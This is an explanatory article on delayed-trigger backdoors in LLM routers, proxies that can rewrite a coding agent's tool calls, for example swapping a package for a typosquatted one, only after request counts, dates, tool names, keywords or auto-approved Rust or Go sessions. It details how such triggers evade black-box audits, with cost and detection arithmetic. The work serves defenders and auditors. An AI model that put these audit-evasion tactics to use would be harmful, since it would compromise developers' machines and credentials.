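# Delayed-trigger backdoors in LLM routers and other proxy software

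## What an LLM router can do, and what a delayed trigger is

An LLM router is a proxy that forwards requests from a piece of software to the provider, the company that runs the large language model (LLM), and returns the answers. Some people call it a relay or gateway, or a reseller if the operator resells access. The software is often an agent, a program that lets a model carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files on the user's machine. The router can read and change every request and answer, so a dishonest operator can make the agent run a command of the operator's choosing on that machine.

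The operator can also have the router pass traffic on unchanged for weeks, or for thousands of requests, and start tampering only when some condition holds. The idea is much older than language models. A logic bomb is code hidden in a program to carry out a harmful function under specified conditions. A common example is code that deletes company files if the programmer who wrote it is fired. When the condition is a date, the code is usually called a time bomb. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) calls the router version conditional delivery and reports finding it in two of the 428 routers tested. A short test of such a router finds nothing wrong because the router isn't tampering with traffic during the test.

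### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a script that downloads a web page. The agent is the client, and by default it talks directly to the provider. Putting a router between them is easy. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the developer sets one variable to the router's address and another to a key issued by the router's operator.

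From then on the client sends everything to that address. Each request contains the model's name, the messages so far, instructions, permissions for the tools that the model may call, and generation settings, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 commercial relays. The client sends the request over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, but that connection ends at the router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router then decrypts the request, checks the customer's key, picks one of the operator's accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential, and sends the request on over a second TLS connection. Company gateways similarly replace a developer's personal credential with the organisation's, according to Anthropic.

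The provider runs the model to produce an answer. The model cannot run anything by itself. It emits a structured request, called a tool call, and the client's code (or, for some tools, the provider's own servers) carries it out and sends back the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. In Anthropic's format, a tool call has an identifier, a tool name and an input, according to *Handle tool calls*. For the developer's script, the tool might be a command line and the input a command that installs *requests*, a popular Python package for fetching web pages.

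The answer goes back the way the request came. The provider encrypts it for the router, which decrypts it, notes how many tokens to bill for, and encrypts it again for the client. The client runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the next request. A single task can take many such rounds, all of which pass through the router. Some clients show each command to the user and wait for approval before running it. In an auto-approved session, the client runs commands without asking. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that most users of coding agents work this way.

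Between the two encrypted connections, the router holds the whole exchange in plain text, including prompts, file contents, command output, any passwords in them, and tool calls. This happens even when the encryption on both connections works correctly. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard for the web's basic protocol, distinguishes a tunnel, which relays messages without reading or changing them, from a gateway, which behaves towards the client as if it were the destination. An LLM router is a gateway. It could hardly work as a tunnel, since it must read at least part of a request to determine where to send it.

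This is also why a router doesn't fit the usual picture of a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker has to break a cipher, forge a certificate or hijack a network route. A router's operator has the same view of the traffic because the user gave it to them, as *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The user agreed only to let the operator read and forward the traffic, but nothing in the set-up prevents the operator from editing it.

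Luo and colleagues split an answer into two parts, *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text that the developer reads and *c* is the part that the agent executes. The agent should execute *c* only if the model produced it. On a direct connection this condition always holds, because whatever arrives came from the provider, so no one had a reason to build a check. With a router in between, the condition can fail, and the agent still executes *c*. TLS does not help, because it only assures the client that it is talking to the router, and the router that it is talking to the provider. No signature lets the agent verify that *c* came from the model. This gap exists even when the router's operator is honest and doesn't exploit it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a developer's commentary on the study by Liu and colleagues, reports that they tried four agent frameworks,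 including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that none checked whether a tool call had arrived intact. They also found no major provider that signs its tool calls, which is the remedy they propose.

### Why people use routers, and why they cannot see past the first one

Given all this, it may seem odd that anyone would use a router. The reasons are mostly good ones. A company may want one place to manage keys, track spending, set budgets, keep audit logs and switch models, which are the uses that Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration* lists. Several of those are security measures in their own right. An individual developer may want a single key for many providers, with a second model to fall back on when the first is down. OpenRouter, a large commercial service of this kind, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and users have downloaded LiteLLM, an open-source router that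 organisations can host themselves, more than 240 million times from one software registry, by the count of Fu and colleagues. (Automated systems download the same software over and over, so the number of users must be far smaller.)

Price and geography also lead people to use these services. OpenAI's official service is not directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for students anywhere. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, including in places where the provider does not offer it, without documenting where the requests go. It identifies 17 such services used in the work behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17. Eleven used the same open-source reselling software, OneAPI or its offshoot NewAPI, so starting such a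 business evidently takes little engineering. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows this market, notes that some buyers also want to collect a model's answers as training data for another model.

A customer of a service like that has no contract worth enforcing and often doesn't know the operator's name. The customer does know that the service has worked so far. That is decent evidence against most kinds of bad service, but much weaker evidence that the operator isn't waiting for a particular moment to misbehave.

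Routers also form chains. Crosley relays an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes it to the model's host. The full plain text is available at all four hops. The developer's client contains the reseller's address but no information about the other three.

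A single malicious intermediary is enough to corrupt an answer, and the others between it and the client will pass the altered answer on because they have no way to detect the change. If the client does notice a problem, the answer may not show which intermediary caused it, as Wu and colleagues observe. Fielding and colleagues note that later requests might also take a different path, often because of load balancing. The machines a customer tested in March may therefore not be the ones that carry the traffic in April, even if the operator of the first router is honest and has changed nothing.

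### Trigger, payload and dormancy

Three terms used to describe logic bombs apply to routers with the same meanings. The trigger is the condition that must hold before the hidden behaviour starts. The payload is the harmful action that follows. Dormancy is the period when the software contains a trigger but behaves normally.

In the example of the developer's script, the model's tool call contains a command to install *requests*. The router delivers that command unchanged until the trigger is true, then delivers a command to install *reqeusts*, with two letters swapped, which is a different package that somebody else has placed in the same public registry. (The example is from Liu and colleagues, as Crosley reports it.) The altered tool call names the same tool and has the same form, and the model's explanation above it still makes sense. The payload is the substitution and whatever the wrong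 package does after installation.

The formal version is short. Fu and colleagues write *q* for the client's request, *h* for the history of the session and *r* for the provider's answer, and they treat tampering as a function ρ that turns these into a different answer, here *r′* = ρ(*q*, *h*, *r*). Xie and colleagues define a faithful relay as one where the answer that the client accepts equals the answer that the provider returned. To get a delayed trigger, add a yes-or-no function *T* of everything the router can observe. Call that *s*; it includes the current request and the history, but also the customer's account, the clock, and any counters that the router keeps. The rule is then:

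- if *T*(*s*) = 0, deliver *r*
- if *T*(*s*) = 1, deliver *r′*

*T* is always 0 for an honest router and always 1 for always-on tampering. Delivery is conditional if *T* is 0 in some states and 1 in others, and it is delayed if the states that make *T* equal to 1 occur only after a period of ordinary use.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a router that relays its first 50 requests untouched and a tester who sends only ten. All ten answers are exactly what the provider sent, so no statistical analysis of them can reveal a difference. The tester has to make *T* true or look at something other than the answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They sent standalone requests, which they say may miss changes that depend on longer conversations, credentials or tool execution.

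Dormancy in this sense can depend on how a customer uses the router, not only on time. If the trigger is a date, every customer has the same dormant period. If it is a type of project, one customer may encounter the payload on the first day while another uses the router for years without encountering it, and both could describe the router accurately. *T* can also return to 0 after reaching 1, so a customer who becomes suspicious and tests the router again may find nothing wrong.

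The two-line rule doesn't show that an answer can differ from *r* without being an attack. Routers convert between providers' formats, reuse stored answers, and may switch to a backup model if the customer has accepted that. Wu and colleagues count all of these as normal operation. A useful definition of tampering must therefore cover only changes that affect what the agent will do. The client also never sees *r*. It can send the same question directly to the provider, but a model will often word its answer differently the second time, so the comparison is rough.

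### What a delayed trigger is not

The attack most similar to a delayed-trigger backdoor is always-on tampering, and the two are easy to confuse because the payload may be identical. Fu and colleagues sort tampering into four levels: the router may replace the answer outright, add a tool call to it, rewrite the surrounding text to match an altered call, or regenerate the whole answer with the altered call worked in. All four describe *how* the answer changes, which is a property of ρ, while a trigger determines *when* it changes. Any of the four can be combined with any trigger or with none, so we can know how well a defence recognises altered answers without knowing whether a test would ever have produced one.

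A router can also search the traffic for passwords and keys, keep copies of what it finds, and still deliver *r* every time. Liu and colleagues treat this silent copying as a separate class of attack. It needs no dormancy because the theft leaves no trace in the answers, so a client could verify every answer perfectly and still have its keys stolen.

Software can also become malicious through an update. In March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An update like this doesn't require a trigger in the earlier versions, and an inspector who read every line of their clean code would have been right to pass it. With a delayed trigger, the harmful code is already there before the trigger fires, and a good enough inspector could find it. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who can read the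 code, but much less to the customer of a router on somebody else's server. The operator can replace the program at any time, and from outside the replacement looks the same as a trigger going off.

A backdoor may be in the model itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuned models on public hubs that can contain malicious behaviour activated by a trigger. The trigger affects how the model produces *r*, so even a router that forwards *r* unchanged would deliver a harmful answer. In prompt injection, where hostile text in a web page or document steers the model, the model also produces the bad tool call itself. A malicious router, by contrast, can make a harmless answer harmful after the model has produced it. Checking that an answer came from the model unaltered therefore protects against a malicious router, but not against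 a backdoored model or prompt injection.

Many legitimate programs also change their behaviour when a condition is met. Trial versions lock features after a set period, and test releases stop working on a fixed date so that people move to the finished product. Their mechanisms are hard to tell apart from a time bomb's, but users know about these limits, whereas a logic bomb is unwanted and undisclosed. Similarly, a router that moves customers to a cheaper model after a monthly quota is not a backdoor if its terms disclose this.

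## What triggers depend on, and which tests each kind escapes

Liu and colleagues sort triggers into five families, which Crosley lists: the number of requests so far, the time, the name of a tool, keywords in the text, and signs of who the user is or how the agent is running. Each family makes *T* depend on a different part of *s*, the information the router can observe. A test that never varies the part *T* depends on will find nothing, however many requests it contains.

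The usual test is a black-box audit, in which the tester sends requests, called probes, and studies the answers without seeing the router's code or machines. API Relay Audit, a free script, runs 13 steps in about two minutes. Its guide, *What is an AI API relay or LLM proxy?*, warns that a clean run does not certify a relay as safe, partly because relays can behave differently under different conditions.

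| Trigger depends on | A test that finds nothing | A change that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Request count | A few probes from a new account | Many more requests on one account, including tasks that produce commands |
| Time window | Any number of probes in one sitting | The same test on different days and at different hours |
| Tool name | Questions that need no tools | A real agent with the tools that the user relies on |
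| Keywords in the content | Standard benchmark prompts | Prompts that resemble the user's own work |
| Signs of the user or agent | A bare script, or an agent that asks before each command | The user's own client, settings and kind of project, on an isolated machine |

### Counts and clocks

A router with a request-count trigger has to keep a running count of requests. Legitimate routers already record token usage for billing and apply rate limits, as Xie and colleagues describe, so a counter is not unusual.

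Whether a test catches the backdoor can depend on whose requests the router counts. If the router keeps a count for each account, a new account starts at zero, so a tester who registers a new account for every audit sees only how it treats new accounts. If it counts by network address, a second account on the same connection continues from the first one's total. If it keeps one count for everybody, other customers' requests add to the total, so the count hides the payload only from the earliest testers, and a later one may see tampering on the first request.

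A working developer can quickly pass a threshold of 50 requests, the example from the previous section. If an agent sends ten requests per task, it passes the threshold on the sixth task. A tester can send more requests from one account, but doesn't know how many are enough. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study by Liu and colleagues, points out that 10, 20 or 30 clean results do not prove a router safe.

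The later requests also have to be ones that the router would tamper with. Wu and colleagues scheduled 185 requests for each pairing of a relay and a model: 135 questions to test the model's accuracy, and 50 requests for code and set-up instructions. That is enough to pass a threshold of 50, but all of them were standalone requests, so a router whose trigger also required a password or a long conversation would have stayed dormant.

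The simplest time-window trigger uses only a clock, with no stored record and no reading of the traffic. Ten thousand probes sent on a Tuesday afternoon can't detect a trigger that fires only on Saturday night. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of logic bombs in Android apps, describes code that could run only when an app market's reviewers are unlikely to be testing. An analyst who has a copy of a program can set the clock forward on their own machine, but the customer of a remote router has to spread the tests over real days and hours.

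Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 relay–model pairs measured twice, seven gained or lost a flag for answering differently from the official model. Four relays had returned tool calls in the first round even though the requests forbade them, and none did so in the second. None of these changes points to a trigger, and some may be ordinary variation in the answers. Still, results from one date did not reliably predict results from the other, and a tester trying to rule out time windows has results from only a few dates.

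A router can also measure time from a customer's signup date, which any billing system stores. A tester then needs an old account to set off the trigger.

### Triggers that read the request

The other three families depend on plain text that the router already handles. A tool's name appears in the list of tools that the client offers the model, and again in any tool call the model returns. Audits that check which model is answering mostly consist of questions that involve no tools. When Wu and colleagues sent requests in Anthropic's format, they offered only a dummy tool called *noop* and told the model not to use it. That suited their purpose of comparing answers, but a trigger tied to the command-line tool could never have fired.

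An attacker loses very little by restricting the payload to one tool, because a customer who only asks questions gives the router no command to alter. To set off such a trigger, a tester has to run an agent that uses its tools. Liu and colleagues did this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do no lasting damage. According to Crosley, they gave the agent a random selection of tasks, some their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, that led it to run shell commands, install packages and edit files. They then executed every tool call that came back and watched for network connections and changes to files.

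Keywords are harder to cover. The word might be in the developer's prompt, a file the agent has read, or the model's answer, and the tester can't list every word an operator might choose. Standard benchmark prompts will miss most of them. The best substitute is text that resembles the user's own work, but using it gives the suspect router the material the tester wants to protect. Testers can avoid exposing real passwords by planting canary credentials, which are keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any later use shows that someone stole them. But if the keyword is a project's real name, the test has to include that name.

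The broadest family of triggers depends on signs of the user or agent, such as the account, the network address, the client software, the project's programming language, and how the agent is running. Routers make some of these distinctions openly. One relay tested by Wu and colleagues required the unmodified official client, and by the second round another had started requiring a named coding client for one of its models. A tester who sends probes from a short script looks different from a developer at work, so a router may treat the two differently.

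The remedy is to copy the developer's set-up, including the client, the mode and the kind of project. If the developer normally uses auto-approved sessions, the test agent must also run whatever it receives without asking for approval, which is sensible only on a disposable machine.

### What the router has to remember

When a trigger uses only the current request, a tester who catches an altered command can send the same request again, perhaps from a colleague's account, and has a fair chance of seeing the alteration again. If the trigger instead depends on a count kept for each account, the colleague may 
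see no alteration, and the original tester appears to have made a mistake.

A trigger that waits for a long conversation doesn't require the router to store earlier messages, because the client sends all the messages so far with each request. A tester can therefore check for this kind of trigger by writing a long history and sending it in a single request. This method doesn't work for triggers that depend on an account's age or the number of requests it has made.

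In a chain of routers, a memory-based trigger also depends on the router's position. A router further along usually receives the credential of the reseller before it, so its count for that account combines all the reseller's customers. A tester who opens a new account with the reseller could already be past the threshold. Triggers based on keywords or tool names don't have this limitation, because every router in the chain receives the full text.

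Ordinary relays may already treat an account differently based on what the customer has sent. During tests by Wu and colleagues, one relay disabled three of their keys after the model refused requests on safety grounds. They don't know the operator's reason, which may be innocent, such as protecting its own accounts with the provider. If the refusals were the cause, the relay was keeping the kind of record that a trigger with memory would need.

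### Choosing victims and avoiding auditors

An operator can set a trigger condition to select victims or to avoid auditors. Tampering only with projects in a certain language selects victims. Waiting for 50 requests is a way to avoid auditors, since a developer's 51st request is worth no more to a thief than the 50th. Tampering only in auto-approved sessions serves both purposes, because no one has to approve the altered command and probably no one is reading closely enough to notice a misspelt package.

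An operator may also try to recognise the audit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for relays, allows for a relay that inspects each prompt and sends suspected probes to the advertised model. Other customers' requests could then go to a cheaper model. These customers get a worse model rather than an altered command, but the trigger works in the same way.

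Samhi and colleagues describe a phone app that checks whether the device's name contains the word "Emulator". Analysts often run suspicious apps in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The app quits if it finds the word and otherwise carries out its malicious activity.

To set off a trigger that selects victims, a test must resemble a worthwhile target, which may take elaborate preparation. But that preparation can easily make the test look like an audit, and a trigger that avoids auditors will then not fire. Public test scripts are poor at disguising an audit because an operator can read them too. Ordinary work is the best test for both kinds of trigger, provided that the customer keeps records and confines the agent to a sandbox.

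### Joined conditions and live decisions

Operators can combine conditions. One of the two triggered routers that Liu and colleagues found in use tampered only when the session appeared to be auto-approved and the project was in Rust or Go, two programming languages. *The Cost of Proxies* lists the mode and the languages as if they were separate triggers. Crosley quotes the study's own wording, which joins them, and the difference is important for testing. If *T*₁ is 1 for an auto-approved session and *T*₂ is 1 for a project in Rust or Go, the joined trigger is

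*T* = *T*₁ × *T*₂

and it equals 1 only when both parts do. Suppose a careful tester tries an auto-approved session on a Python project, and then a Rust project with every command awaiting approval. Each test meets half of the condition, and both come back clean. Changing one feature at a time, normally good experimental practice, never finds this trigger.

With only four settings to try in each of the five families, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations to test, before repeating any. An auditor vouching for a router to the general public would have to consider all of them, but a single customer can be harmed only by the combinations that occur in their own work.

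The five families may not cover every trigger. Liu and colleagues caution that the routers they tested may have had other conditions that their probes did not activate. TriggerScope, an earlier detector of logic bombs in Android apps, was limited by an incomplete list. It looked only for conditions involving time, location and text messages, so, as Samhi and colleagues point out, it could not have identified the emulator check, which depends on none of them.

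An operator can also decide by hand when to tamper, without writing a condition into the code. Xie and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the router's machine, can run any code on it, and can change its databases. Such a person could look through the traffic, pick a customer, and switch the tampering on for an hour. An inspector would find no trigger in the code, and at most the ability to change answers. *T* would no longer be a function of *s*, so no choice of requests could reliably make it equal 1.

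Choosing by hand would look from outside like a time window with no pattern. It takes a person's attention, so it seems better suited to a few valuable targets than to thousands of small thefts. None of the changes in the table helps much against it, so the customer would need a check that covers every answer, including those that arrive long after the audit.

### Rarity and reach

A narrower trigger is less likely to be set off by tests, but it also reaches fewer victims. A simulation by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of how much rarity can help a dishonest operator. They mixed answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and counted how often their accuracy test flagged the mixture. The test flagged every run when all the answers came from Luna, 77.7% of runs when half did, 4.0% when a quarter did, and none when a tenth did.

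Luna was an unusually hard substitute to detect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a tenth of the answers in place of Claude Opus 5, the test flagged 94.1% of runs. These figures also concern model substitution, where one wrong answer is weak evidence because the right model makes mistakes too. A single command that installs an attacker's package could be conclusive if the tester recognises it. How much an attacker gains by altering answers rarely therefore depends heavily on how conspicuous each altered answer is.

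The simulation also picked answers at random, whereas a trigger picks them by a condition. Reach depends on the share of customers' sessions that meet the condition, and the risk of exposure depends on the share of test sessions that meet it. These shares can be very different with a trigger, but random selection makes them the same, so the operator can't lower one without lowering the other.

Liu and colleagues also set up weakly secured decoy routers, which attracted other people's traffic, and 401 of the 440 coding-agent sessions (91%) that passed through them were auto-approved. If those sessions were typical, an operator who tampered only with auto-approved sessions would miss just 9% of the possible targets, and an audit that never used auto-approval could not detect the tampering. They may not be typical, because the traffic came through routes that had picked up insecure relays. Liu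 and colleagues note that plain injection, without a trigger, would have been enough to change the commands that the 401 sessions executed.

Waiting for 50 requests similarly loses the attacker few victims, as it spares only light users and the first few tasks of everyone else. The condition on Rust and Go presumably loses far more, because it excludes every developer who works in other languages. How many victims an attacker must give up to escape tests also depends partly on the testers. If their sessions look like those of ordinary customers, the trigger will fire in similar shares of test and customer sessions, and the attacker can escape the tests only by giving up victims.

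## Theory: when waiting pays and what a clean record proves

A router that behaves normally for a customer's first 50 requests steals nothing during them, and a router with a narrow trigger never attacks most customers. Forgoing those gains makes sense only if the operator expects larger ones later or elsewhere. Economists and network researchers studied this tradeoff long before language model access was resold, and simple arithmetic shows when waiting is worthwhile. Customers, in turn, must judge how likely the next answer is to be clean after a long run of clean ones.

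### Trust as an investment

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, not promises, so people gain by building a reputation through accurate information or useful services. This is one reason long-term arrangements can last without binding contracts. It also gives a person with bad motives a reason to behave like one with good motives for a while, and Sobel describes when exploiting the reputation is worthwhile.

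This depends on customers being unsure what the operator wants. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle about games with a known number of rounds. If everyone knows that a router's operator will cheat on the last day of business, no customer will come that day. The operator then has no reason to behave well the day before, so customers stay away then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day. Kreps and Wilson show that a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want is enough to make a reputation worth building. Customers who think an operator might prefer honest business will keep coming, so a dishonest operator can profit by behaving like an honest one.

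These theories usually assume that customers can see past outcomes. The economist Harry Pei studies a market in which every kind of seller can gain by betraying trust, and each buyer observes all past outcomes before deciding whether to buy. A router's customers observe much less. A developer whose agent installed the wrong package may never find out, and may therefore keep recommending the service.

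### On-off attacks

Computer networks have a version of the same problem. Machines that depend on one another can keep trust scores for their neighbours, raising them after good service and lowering them after bad. *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) examines attacks on such scores in ad hoc networks, where devices pass on each other's traffic without a central operator. In an on-off attack, a machine alternates between good and bad behaviour to keep its score acceptable. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) uses the notation *n*G-*m*B for *n* good acts followed by *m* bad ones. If a system keeps any neighbour with a success rate of at least 90%, a 9G-1B attacker can stay indefinitely.

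A 90% standard allows for the fact that honest machines fail too. In peer-to-peer video streaming, viewers' computers pass pieces of the video to one another, and a bad connection can accidentally damage a piece. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) points out that on-off attackers exploit the allowance most trust systems make for such accidents. It proposes making trust fall faster than it rises. If trust falls by 20 points for a bad piece and rises by one point for a good one, the 9G-1B attacker loses 11 points in every cycle, but so does an honest computer that damages one piece in ten. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) try to solve this problem with a scheme for restoring lost trust that distinguishes temporary errors from disguised malice.

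Another defence is to make trust build slowly. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) adds a correction to its trust formula so that a server can't reach a high score after a few good interactions. This would be a poor defence against a router operator, because the operator earns ordinary income while behaving well.

*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) tests a longer wait in a simulated reputation system for the chip supply chain, where "sleeper agents" behave well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. Their reputation ends up where it would have been had they behaved badly from the start, and the paper concludes that the good phase brings no long-term advantage. However, this result covers only reputation scores, not how much a sleeper could take before its score fell. An attacker who steals the password to a company's servers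 may not need a long-term advantage.

All these defences also depend on someone noticing the misbehaviour. A viewer usually notices damaged video, but a router's customer never sees the provider's original answer, and a misspelt package name might be the model's own mistake. The router can therefore tamper with answers and keep a perfect reputation.

### The price of a betrayal

Let *h* be the operator's honest income per day, and *d* the discount factor, which is what one unit of tomorrow's income is worth today. An operator who stays honest for ever has a business worth

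*h* + *dh* + *d*²*h* + … = *h*/(1 − *d*)

With *h* = 100 and *d* = 0.99, that comes to 10,000, or a hundred days' income. The discount of 1% a day includes the risk that the business ends for some other reason, so it can be much higher than any reasonable interest rate. If a provider has a 1% chance each day of finding and closing a reseller's accounts, *d* is about 0.99 even for an operator who doesn't mind waiting for money.

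Now let the operator betray every customer at once, take *G*, and lose the business. This beats lasting honesty when

*G* > *h*/(1 − *d*)

so in the example a haul of 12,000 is worth it and one of 8,000 is not.

If the haul is big enough today and will be the same tomorrow, the operator should take it today. Waiting one day brings in *h* and then a haul of *G*′, so it pays only if *h* + *dG*′ > *G*. When today's haul is 15,000, tomorrow's has to be about a third of one percent larger. A growing router's haul can easily grow that much, since each new customer brings more passwords and more machines on which to run commands. Once growth stalls, the operator does better to take the haul.

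A router that waits for a customer's 51st request has a different purpose, because it isn't waiting for the haul to grow. Its operator wants to steal and stay in business. Say that selective tampering brings in an extra *g* per day, and that each day there is a chance *p* that somebody exposes it and the business ends. The value *V* of carrying on like this is today's income plus the discounted value of still being in business tomorrow:

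*V* = (*h* + *g*) + *d*(1 − *p*)*V*

which gives

*V* = (*h* + *g*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*))

Setting this equal to *h*/(1 − *d*) gives the detection chance at which tampering stops paying:

*p*\* = *g*(1 − *d*)/(*hd*)

With *h* = 100, *d* = 0.99 and *g* = 50, *p*\* is about 0.5%. The dishonest business is worth about 13,600 at a daily detection risk of 0.1% and about 7,500 at 1%, compared with 10,000 for the honest one. So for an operator who earns 100 a day honestly, stealing an extra 50 a day makes sense only if they expect to go undetected for more than about 200 days on average.

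That standard is surprisingly strict, and it depends on the operator having future gains to lose. The following table keeps *h* at 100 and varies the other figures.

| Discount factor *d* | Value of lasting honesty | Break-even daily risk if *g* = 50 | Break-even daily risk if *g* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 2.6% | 26.3% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 55.6% |

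An operator who expects to be out of business within two weeks can accept risks that would ruin one with a more secure future. This is a reason to worry more about resellers who would lose their supply if the provider noticed them.

The same formula can be used to value a trigger. Suppose that always-on tampering would bring in an extra 200 a day with a 4% daily risk of exposure. The business would then be worth about 6,000, so the operator would do better to stay honest. If a trigger cuts the extra income to 50 a day but the daily risk to 0.2%, the business is worth about 12,500. These figures are invented, but in general a trigger can turn a fraud that doesn't pay into one that does, as long as it lowers the risk by much more than it lowers the takings.

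### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the model, an exposed operator loses the business but faces no other penalty. Adding a fine of 10,000 on exposure, equal to the value of the honest business, cuts the break-even risk from 0.5% to 0.25%. Crosley advises customers to trust a router only if they have some outside basis for it, such as a known team, a contract, or a jurisdiction where they could enforce one. Each of these increases what the operator would lose if exposed. An anonymous marketplace seller may face no fine and may be able to reopen quickly under another name, in which case the seller would lose less than the full value of the business.

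Detection may not put a relay out of business. Wu and colleagues identify relays by labels such as R11, so a relay that they flag presumably keeps its customers. Only public exposure counts towards *p*. On the other hand, real customers may keep records, whereas the model assumes that tampering can be exposed only on the day it happens. Someone who works out in June what happened in March can expose an operator who stopped tampering in April.

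The most serious omission is that the person who betrays the customers may not be the one who earned their trust. An intruder who breaks into an honest router, or someone who buys a popular service to abuse it, has no honest income to lose. For them *h* is zero and any positive *g* is worth taking, whatever the risk to the business. The same applies to the operator of a free router with no other income. Several of the best-documented cases of patient attackers involve trusted software that changed hands, so the good intentions of whoever built a clean record are only partly reassuring.

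### What a run of clean answers shows

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of operations. They pointed out that when something has not gone wrong in *n* operations, its risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The rule is easy to derive. Let *u* be the chance that a router alters any one answer, and assume that this chance is the same for every answer and independent of the others. The probability that *n* answers are all clean is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *u* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

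(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*. Ten clean answers give a limit of 26%. The 3/*n* approximation would give 30%, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only above 30 cases. A hundred clean answers give a limit of about 3%, and a thousand about 0.3%. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in 20.

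Even when the assumptions hold, the limit is often too high to be reassuring. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye injected to make X-rays clearer. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. Similarly, a router that has returned 167 clean answers could still be altering 1.8% of its answers. At that rate, an agent that receives 500 answers a week would get about nine altered ones.

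Winkler and colleagues object to using the limit this way. They would rather express what people already know as a probability distribution and update it with the data. If doctors expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, the upper limit from the same 167 patients falls to 0.11%. The limit depends heavily on the starting assumptions, and even the supposedly neutral ones in common use give quite different limits when nothing has gone wrong yet.

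Their approach is useful for routers because it shows what a short test can achieve. Suppose that out of 1,000 routers, 20 alter every install command, five do so only after 50 requests from the same account, and the rest are honest. A customer who picks one at random has a 2.5% chance of getting a bad one. A ten-request test that includes an install command takes two minutes and exposes all 20 of the always-on routers. If the test comes back clean, the customer has one of the other 980, and the chance that it is bad drops to about 0.5%. Repeating the test on a fresh account every day for a year would not lower that figure, because the five remaining bad routers would pass every time.

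### How 10,000 clean answers can mean nothing

The 3/*n* rule fails here because it assumes that answers are independent. Suppose an auditor opens 1,000 accounts with a router, sends ten requests from each, and gets 10,000 clean answers. According to the rule, the router alters at most 0.03% of answers. But if the router counts requests by account and starts tampering after 50, the auditor could not have detected it. A developer who sends 500 requests from one account is exposed on 450 of them, or 90%.

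A single account that sent 60 requests, the last ten of them tasks that lead to install commands, would have been a far better test than the 10,000 requests. The auditor had observed the same thing a thousand times: how this router treats a new account. A drug trial would have the same flaw if it followed 10,000 patients for ten days each to look for a side effect that takes two months to appear.

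The 3,332 responses in which Wu and colleagues confirmed no injection would likewise give a limit of 0.09%, but only for similar requests from similar accounts.

The rule still partly works if the customer counts whole sessions, drawn at random from their real work, instead of single answers. A customer who checks 300 such sessions closely and finds nothing can reasonably conclude that the router tampers with at most about 1% of their sessions. This holds even if the tampering depends on a trigger, because the trigger's conditions occur about as often in the sample as in the work. The figure applies only to the period and kind of work sampled, so it doesn't rule out a trigger set for a later date or an operator who decides by hand when to start.

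### Counting the sessions that meet the condition

For a test designed in advance, the useful number is the share of test sessions that would satisfy the trigger. Call it *c*. The chance that at least one of *m* independent sessions satisfies it is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵐ

If 10% of test sessions meet the condition, a tester needs 29 sessions for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. At 1% the tester needs 299, and at 0.1% nearly 3,000. If no test session can meet the condition, *c* is zero, and so is the chance of meeting it, for any *m*.

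When a trigger has several conditions, *c* is the share of sessions that meet all of them. The router described earlier tampered only in auto-approved sessions on Rust or Go projects. A tester who uses auto-approval in half the sessions and Rust or Go in a fifth, choosing each independently at random, gets both in 10% of sessions, so 29 sessions will probably be enough. A third condition, met by half of those sessions, lowers *c* to 5% and raises the number needed to 59. *c* is zero for a tester who never uses auto-approval on a Rust or Go project.

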